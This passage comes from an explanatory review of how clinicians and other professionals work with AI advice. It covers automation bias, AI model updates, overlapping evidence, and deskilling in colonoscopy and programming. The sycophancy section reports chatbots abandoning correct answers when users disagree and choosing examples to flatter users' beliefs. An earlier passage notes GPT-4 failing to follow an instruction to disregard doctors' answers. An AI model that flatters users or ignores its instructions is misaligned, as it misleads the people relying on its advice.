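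That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had no errors added. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

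Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. It may still have helped, but we can't tell whether it did or how much, because the trial had no group of untrained doctors who received the same errors.

Professional experience helps people resist bad AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

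The Berlin students who saw the aid fail early became more careful, whereas the radiologists began with a run of correct answers, which gave them reason to relax. Most people who start using a good AI system will have the radiologists' experience unless someone deliberately arranges for them to see it fail early.

### Asking the doctor to decide first

A simple change to the workflow is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to think about the case, and any disagreement becomes obvious. About 31% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis already came from this arrangement, so deciding first has not been enough to produce synergy reliably.

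Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared two ways of using AI advice with 70 American doctors. They wrote instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner that analysed each case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited discussion. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The others wrote down their own answers first, gave them to the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

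| Who produced the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI whether they saw its analysis before or after making their own decision. Deciding first did not improve the result, and the three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

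The reason may be that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor had decided first, all three of her diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. GPT-4 was told to disregard the doctor's answers but evidently did not always do so, and a second opinion that repeats the first adds less. This seems easy to fix by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and only then showing each the other's.

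The trial's conditions also didn't favor deciding first. Forming an independent view is meant to protect people when the machine is wrong, but this AI usually gave good answers, so doctors who relied on it mostly gained. A fairer test would include wrong advice, as the trial in Pakistan did. Even with this AI, revising their answers lowered the doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases, though it raised them in 36%.

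Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over unaided doctors to the collaborative design, because the earlier American trial used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and found almost no benefit. The comparison is suggestive, but the trials took place in different years and the doctors differed in experience. Only 8% of those in the later trial were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Doctors who decided first may also have improved partly because they could look at the case again. The researchers would have needed a third group using ordinary GPT-4 to isolate the effect of the design.

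Dividing the work between the person and the AI is a bigger change than changing the order in which they give opinions. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average synergy in those experiments was positive (g = 0.22), but it could easily have been due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that divided the work came closer to synergy than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this too is a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that split easily.

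### Flagging doubtful answers

The clearest evidence for changing the machine comes from a trial in which all the doctors had already had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) let 72 doctors consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on a benchmark, and a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families each rated the recommendation, and the doctors saw the average.

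The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the cues raised scores by about 15 points on each. Wrong advice seems to have lowered doctors' scores by roughly twice as much in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

All the doctors had received AI training, so the cues improved performance beyond any gains from that training. The trial can't show which cue caused the improvement, but the traffic light is more likely. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help a doctor identify the three bad recommendations.

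The traffic light might work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the other three models had a good chance of detecting them. Real errors may come from a gap in medical knowledge or a misleading detail that leads all the models to the same wrong answer. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors and the other models share 60 of them. The light will show green beside those 60 wrong answers, and doctors who have learned to trust it may check them less carefully. Developers could check how well the cues work by testing them on errors that a system makes naturally.

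### Comparing training with redesign

None of these experiments compares training with redesign. The Berlin studies varied what people had experienced and kept the aid the same, while the traffic-light trial changed the display for people who had all had AI training. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied both how much an aid automates and how much experience operators have with it, but in separate experiments. Such results can't show whether a hospital with a fixed budget should spend it on training or on better software.

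A direct test would randomly assign doctors to receive training, a redesigned system, both or neither. The training should include realistic failures of several kinds, with feedback after each case, since a lecture or a warning seems to do little. The redesigned system might analyse each case independently, explain its answers and flag the doubtful ones. The training and the redesign should cost about the same per doctor. Doctors who receive no training should spend the same number of hours on an unrelated course, so that extra attention from the researchers cannot explain the results.

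The fourth group matters because the two measures may work better together than their separate effects suggest, as feedback and explanations did in the reanalysis. An experiment that only compared one with the other would miss this.

Such a trial would have to be larger than those in Pakistan. If doctors' average scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the trial would need about 90 doctors in each group, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference between training and redesign at the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers should also test the AI alone, to see whether any group achieves synergy.

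Researchers testing whether training helps doctors use AI advice should use the AI's natural errors instead of planted ones and count the most harmful mistakes separately. A second test six months later would show how much of the training had faded. It should include some cases without the AI to check whether the doctors had lost skill by relying on it. The researchers could then install a new version of the AI and test everyone again. Doctors who had memorised the old version's weaknesses might do worse than before, while the performance of those who had learned to check its answers should drop much less.

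## What is lost when the machine is made to suit people

A doctor who has used one version of an AI system for a year knows roughly when to believe it. That knowledge can be wrong for a new version, even one that makes fewer mistakes overall. The developer can reduce this problem by training the new version to be right where the old one was right, but the new version may then be less accurate than it could have been. Fitting a machine to people can also make it less useful as an independent check, because people learn little from a machine that uses the same information they do and reaches the same conclusions.

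### More accurate updates that hurt the team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a compatibility score to measure how far an update disrupts what users have learned. The score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so an update that gets all of them right scores 100%.

A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of an AI that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. A doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces this 95% accurate version with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 600 of them elderly. She accepts the AI's predictions for the elderly patients and judges the others herself, with 90% accuracy.

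| Correct predictions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI on 600 elderly patients | 600 | 580 |
| AI on 400 younger patients | 350 | 400 |
| AI alone, all patients | 950 | 980 |
| Doctor and AI together | 600 + 360 = 960 | 580 + 360 = 940 |

The AI makes 30 fewer mistakes, but the team makes 20 more. The doctor would now do best to accept every answer, but she has no reason to think so until she sees what happens to the patients.

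The new version keeps 930 of the old one's 950 correct answers, so its compatibility score is 98%, even though all 20 of its errors are new. Bansal and colleagues write that the score falls to zero when all of an update's errors are new, but an accurate system makes too few errors to lower it much. A developer therefore also needs to know where the new errors fall, since 20 errors on younger patients would have done this doctor no harm. The paper's stricter "local" definition helps because it covers only the cases in which a particular user trusted the AI.

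Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who played a game of spotting defective objects with help from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so workers could improve only by learning when to trust Marvin. It failed on objects that fit a simple pattern, such as blue squares. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no net gain or loss.

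Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares. These workers did better than those who got no update. For others the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right, and they did worse than workers who had kept the less accurate version.

The payoffs and the length of the game contributed to this result. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update was worth 15 cents to that worker, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer. In a longer game, the gains from an incompatible update could exceed the losses workers took while learning the new pattern. But these workers saw the result after every object,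 whereas the doctor may wait weeks. She may also be slow to suspect a problem, since research reviewed in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse.

### The price of compatibility

Ordinary training does not necessarily preserve compatibility when a model is updated. Bansal and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second set was better at all three tasks, but its compatibility scores with the first set were only 40% to 76%.

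Bansal and colleagues' remedy changes the loss used in training. The standard loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. They add w times that loss on every example the old version got right, making the total there −(1 + w) log p. If w is 2, those examples count three times as much as the rest, so a new version that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 if the old version was wrong and 2.08 if it was right.

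Raising w made the new versions more compatible. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, but much more as compatibility approached its maximum. One likely reason is that some of the old version's correct answers were lucky. If it correctly predicted that a healthy young borrower with a good income would default, a new version can keep that answer only by learning something false about similar borrowers.

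Developers have since found ways to reduce this loss. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and much more for a few people. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a method by Schumann and colleagues that blends the parameters of the old and new versions, which reduces new errors while preserving the improvement.

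Updates also make language models fail on problems they used to solve. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to fairly small, openly available models. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of these, so every update lost at least 8% of the old version's solutions. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would predict these failures, but none worked best for every task and update. They suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old version, which would mean keeping both in service.

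### Whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate

Accuracy can matter less than it seems even if the developer never updates the system. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) consider a user who either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses b points. If she works out her own answer, she also loses c points for the effort. If her own answers are right with probability a, she should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least a − c/(1 + b). For a user who is always right, with b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 75%.

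An operator who ignores the AI when its confidence is below a threshold gets no benefit from its accuracy on those cases. A developer can sacrifice accuracy there so that the AI gives more answers that are both confident and correct. On one artificial dataset, this reduced a classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's average score from 0.593 to 0.654 points.

Training the AI to maximize the team's expected score, calculated from the AI's own probabilities, did not improve the team's actual score on real data. In tests of two kinds of classifier on four datasets, the actual score fell in all eight comparisons, although the expected score rose in six. On one set of credit data, the AI learned to have low confidence in every prediction, so the user had to do all the work. The users were also simulated and followed the confidence threshold perfectly. The argument that the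 most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is sound, but these experiments don't give developers a reliable way to build a better one.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had more success with chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). The strongest chess engines, like the agents that learned *Overcooked* by self-play, often make moves that only an equally strong partner can follow up. The researchers paired strong engines with a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult.

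They built three engines to suit this partner. The first looked ahead using Maia's predictions of what people would play. The second chose the move that was best on average across the possibilities for who would make the next two moves. The third was Leela, a superhuman engine, trained further on games played by such mixed teams. Each engine then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia.

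| Engine built for a weak partner | Score with Maia, against Leela and Maia | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead using Maia's predictions | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Averages over who moves next | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela with further training | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three engines lost heavily to Leela when playing alone but beat it when playing in teams. The most successful engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, each losing 0.21 percentage points more winning probability. But its partner's moves each lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner.

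Part of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player, which has no equivalent when a doctor and an AI diagnose a patient. When Hamade and colleagues changed the engine to try only to help its partner, its score fell to 57%, which is still a win but a smaller one.

The engines were also compatible only with partners similar to the one they were designed for. When the best engine played with programs imitating 23 individual people, its median score was 53.3%. When its partner was a weakened conventional engine, about as strong as Maia but different in style, it lost, scoring 44%. The researchers did not test any of the engines with human partners.

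### Counting the same evidence twice

A chess engine that suits its partner still contributes moves that the partner could not have found. An adviser that relies on the same evidence as its user contributes much less, and the user may not notice. Suppose an estate agent and an AI both value a house at £300,000, mainly because of what the house next door sold for. Their agreement adds little to the evidence from that sale, so an estate agent who treats it as confirmation is counting the same sale twice.

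*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. Overlap, L, is the share of the machine's information that the person already has. If the machine uses ten pieces of evidence and the person has three of them, L is 0.3.

In the model, each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by its average squared error. The general knowledge that everyone starts with, such as typical local prices, has precision t0. The person's own evidence has precision tH, and the machine's has tA. Working alone, each combines its own evidence with the general knowledge. The person's average squared error, or loss, is then 1/(t0 + tH), and the machine's is 1/(t0 + tA). When all three precisions are 1, each has a loss of 0.50.

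A person who believes that the machine's evidence is entirely separate from hers will weight each source by its precision. With three equal sources, she gives each a third of the weight, so her error is a third of the sum of the three errors. If the sources really were independent, her loss would be (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 0.33. But shared evidence makes her error and the machine's tend to go in the same direction, which adds 2L to the sum inside the brackets. With T = t0 + tH + tA, the general formula is:

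Team loss = 1/T + 2·L·tA/T²

The model also gives the loss for an ideal user, who knows the overlap and gives the machine credit only for what is new.

| Overlap | User who counts shared evidence twice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

At an overlap of 0.3, double-counting hardly matters, and the team does worse than with no overlap mainly because the machine has less to add. At 0.9, even an ideal user gains almost nothing from the machine, and a user who counts the evidence twice would do better without it. The user who double-counts will also be too confident, since she believes her loss is 0.33 regardless of the overlap.

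### When the AI helps, harms or should act alone

In this model, adding a weak machine reduces the loss by providing more evidence, but double-counting increases the loss by 2L times as much, where L is the overlap. If L is below 0.5, even a poor machine helps. If L is above 0.5, the machine makes the person perform worse unless its precision exceeds (t0 + tH)(2L − 1).

A very precise machine creates the opposite problem, because the person's double-counting can make the answer worse than the machine's alone. The point at which the machine should act alone also depends on the overlap. The boundaries below are for t0 = tH = 1.

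| Overlap | Person alone does best | Team does best | Machine alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Machine's precision below 2.19 | Above 2.19 |
| 0.6 | Machine's precision below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 0.9 | Machine's precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Synergy is possible here only when the overlap is below 0.75. For other precisions, L must be less than 1/2 + tH/(2(t0 + tH)).

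Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people keep using them in the same way, the machine alone will eventually do best. This depends on people's failure to allow properly for evidence they share with the machine, as well as on the machine's ability. The ideal user never loses by seeing the machine's answer and never does worse than the machine, so for her both boundaries disappear. Training that made people better at allowing for shared evidence would shrink the range in which a weak machine harms them and raise the precision at which a strong one should replace them. A display could have a similar effect by showing the estate agent that the AI's valuation relied on the house next door.

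If the machine already has all of the person's information, even an ideal user can only match the machine's performance. The model measures only average squared error, so it does not capture the risk of rare disasters.

### Whether people really double-count

The model relies on the strong assumptions that the person knows exactly how precise she and the machine are, misjudges only how much their evidence overlaps, and never learns from experience. In the model, the machine improves by drawing more evidence at random from a fixed pool, so the overlap stays about the same. A new sensor or data source would break that assumption.

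In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested a version of the model that adds trust, the weight people give the AI compared with what an ideal user would give it. They used data from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw a chatbot's response.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
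|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People working alone were right 61.2% of the time, so both chatbots helped them a great deal. GPT-4o did better alone than with people, while the difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. The estimated overlap was far below the level at which double-counting does serious harm, though it reached about 0.20 in mathematics. The overlap also differed between the chatbots, which suggests that it depends on the AI as well as the subject.

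People's main mistake was to trust the AI too little, giving its evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight. The data ruled out the possibility that they ignored the overlap completely. Kong and colleagues estimate that weighing GPT-4o's answers properly would have raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its errors.

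Too little trust can even protect people who double-count. In this version of the model, a weak AI harms a fully trusting user who ignores overlap when the overlap exceeds 0.5. If that user instead gives the AI 28% of the ideal weight, the harm begins at an overlap of about 0.86. Experts who work from the same scans or records as their AI may well have a higher overlap than these online workers, but Kong and colleagues did not study such experts.

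### Assistants that agree with their users

Overlap is complete when an assistant only repeats what its user believes. When all precisions in the model equal 1, a person who hears her own estimate again and mistakes it for new evidence has a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.50 if she had asked nobody. Amine Bennouna, one of the model's developers, calls such an assistant "just an echo chamber" in Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

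Chatbots often tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people tend to prefer agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites Fanous and colleagues (2025), who found that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. It also cites Rathje and colleagues (2025), whose participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbots that gave them again.

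Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly logical person can be misled if she doesn't realise that the assistant is choosing its examples to fit her theory. If 30% of people start with the right theory, about 30% will still have it after many such examples, but nearly everyone will be more certain.

In one experiment, 557 people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people suppose that the numbers must also go up by two. An AI then showed the participants further sequences. Those who had made this assumption would learn nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but could see from 2-8-14 that they were wrong, because its numbers are all even but don't go up by two.

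| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the person | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses. It may have shown 8-10-12 because that is an obvious next sequence, rather than because of a tendency to please people. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but far too few to explain a fivefold difference.

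Random sequences also helped about twice as many people as contradictory ones. An assistant that always contradicts its user still lets her guess determine what it shows her. Telling AI systems to argue more may therefore work less well than having them examine the evidence before they learn what the user thinks.

This was a five-minute puzzle, and agreement seems to do less harm in more ordinary decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a measurably sycophantic chatbot across a broad set of tasks and found that its advice still improved people's accuracy on average where there was a right answer. The advice also made people's choices more alike, but this effect was weaker when the chatbot was made more sycophantic. A flattering assistant can still be useful if it is much better informed than its user, though it would probably be more useful if it flattered less.

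Developers may worry that users will dislike a franker assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant's respect for them at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for a highly sycophantic one. But they rated an ordinary assistant about as highly as the sycophantic ones, so an assistant does not need extra flattery to seem respectful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also found little evidence that users' choices or market pressure push developers towards more harmful forms of sycophancy.

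### Predictable machines and agreeable ones

People may be equally comfortable with a predictable machine and an agreeable one, but predictability is useful only if they can tell when the machine will be right. A bathroom scale is predictable, and its reading doesn't depend on what its user hopes to see. If an assistant always endorses its user's diagnosis, she can foresee its answer but not whether the answer is correct.

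Compatible updates make a machine more predictable without training it to agree with its users. The training penalizes new errors on cases the old version got right, including those where its answer surprised the user. A familiar feel does not by itself make a machine predictable. For example, the MCAS software made the Boeing 737 MAX handle like older 737s, but only until a sensor failed.

A developer can test whether the AI tends to agree with the doctor by submitting the same scan twice, with a different opinion in the doctor's note each time. The diagnosis should not change unless the note contains new evidence. Testing predictability takes longer because real users have to work with the system for a while before the developer shows them new cases and asks where it will go wrong.

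Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Such a machine would often disagree with its users, who might then trust it even less than the people in Kong's data trusted GPT-4o. It would be easier to trust if its strengths followed a clear pattern. A radiologist could learn that a system is good at finding hairline fractures behind other bones, and consult it on those X-rays without knowing what it will find.

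## What is lost when people are made to suit the machine

A radiologist who relies on a dependable system to find hairline fractures gets less practice at finding them herself. She has adapted sensibly to the machine, but when it is out of service, she may miss fractures she would once have caught. Her knowledge of how it behaves may become useless when the developer updates it. And if she signs a report that omits a fracture the system missed, the hospital will probably hold her responsible.

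### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote the classic account of lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits. She considered an operator who must take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can adjust a process by hand with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching the process may control it like a beginner. The expert may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal.

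Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people recall best what they use often, and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation.

In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that idea was "laughable". Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on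 operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge reasoned from psychology and examples, and did not measure how much skill operators lose. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

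Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial in which they switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the doctors' performance in the three months before the system arrived with their performance on days without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

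| Examinations | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect the doctors had come to rely on the AI and became less attentive without it.

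The last row of the table gives a reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas less often with the AI on than they had before the clinics owned it. If deskilling explains this, the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for. A change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered detection both with and without the AI, and both changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed. In a reply to a letter of the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics, three of the researchers said they had designed the study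 to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested whether any loss persists. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

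| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. This is evidence against lasting deskilling but does not rule it out. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out small polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors were missing.

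Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but fallen into a habit of waiting for the machine to mark something, which would wear off once they stopped using it. If so, a one-day breakdown should worry a hospital more than giving up the system for good.

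### Skills that people never acquire

All these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they used the AI. Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Bergh and Vassar observed something like this in 55 computer science students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). The students wrote three short programs, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and then answered questions about the tasks without help.

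| Average score | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 89% | 69% |
| Questions straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| The same questions 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little in two days. The ChatGPT group scored lower at the end because they had learned less at the start. The questions were partly about details of these particular programs, so the results don't show that the students became worse programmers.

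Working developers can miss out on learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 of them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant. That half did not finish significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, so they got the practice they would need to supervise an AI that writes code.

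How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%, though they saved only two or three minutes. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their work, and they were the slowest group and scored lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed.

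Averages across studies are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. Students who had learned with AI did much better than others if they could also use it in the exam (g = 0.76), but there was no detectable difference if they could not (g = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar result for 572 students in a session learning Esperanto. Learning with AI therefore does not usually seem to leave people much worse off, but good work produced with AI is poor evidence that they have learned anything.

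Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that AI's effect on learners depends on whether it replaces their practice or supports it. He cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. Ordinary ChatGPT raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades. Some people learn from AI while working. In a call centre that Yao describes, staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

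Employers will find it harder to notice when new staff fail to acquire a skill than when existing staff lose one. Suppose doctors who trained before AI find adenomas in 28% of unaided examinations, and doctors who trained with it find them in 20%. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its original doctors with AI-trained ones each year, its unaided detection rate will fall to 24% in five years. Testing each doctor annually for decline would not reveal this, because no individual doctor has got worse. A refresher course would not help the newcomers much, because they never had the skill it is meant to restore.

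New staff may also get less teaching from senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, and 12 of the 13 accounts describe juniors asking AI the everyday questions about how to write code that they used to ask senior colleagues. Juniors still ask seniors about the project's conventions and larger design decisions, but the seniors have fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

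### Skills worth giving up

Van de Sande and colleagues think "deskilling" is often the wrong word for what happens when a machine reliably takes over part of a job. People practise that part less and can attend to something else. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps might inspect more of the bowel lining or judge more carefully which polyps matter. The researchers compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with it switched off, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators.

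Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is available. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before they have AI. Once they are used to it, they find them in 33% of examinations with the AI and 22% without. Patients as a whole gain if the AI is available for more than 55% of examinations. But if the AI caused the whole fall in Poland, even constant availability would not have been enough there, because the doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before it arrived.

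People can safely forget long division because calculators almost never get it wrong and a broken one is usually obvious. When an AI system misses a polyp, no alert appears, and only a doctor who can still find polyps without help will notice. Hospitals therefore have a better case for letting doctors forget how to do a calculation by hand than for letting them lose the ability to spot polyps themselves.

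### Training that goes out of date

If an update is incompatible with what operators have learned about a machine, someone has to pay to retrain them. The penalties Boeing accepted in its 737 MAX contract with Southwest Airlines give some idea of how much airlines want to avoid this.

Software changes more often than aircraft do. A hospital that gave 300 doctors a 20-hour AI course, like the one in Pakistan, would use 6,000 hours of their time, or about three and a half years of work for one doctor. If the AI had four new versions a year and each made a quarter of the course out of date, the doctors would need another 6,000 hours of training every year. Teaching them mainly how to check the AI's answers would reduce this retraining.

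Operators also change their habits as they get used to a system. In sessions of no more than 35 minutes, four of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment went from asking the assistant a question or two to letting it write all the code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over a longer period. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

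These users seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, since people who approve hundreds of harmless actions soon stop reading them. It could also reflect growing complacency, and the number of interruptions does not show whether users caught the errors that mattered. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it, which would make the experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed.

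Other evidence suggests that people can become less careful when a machine performs well. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Yao summarises, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. If an update then made the tool worse at some part of the job, they would be slow to notice.

### The moral crumple zone

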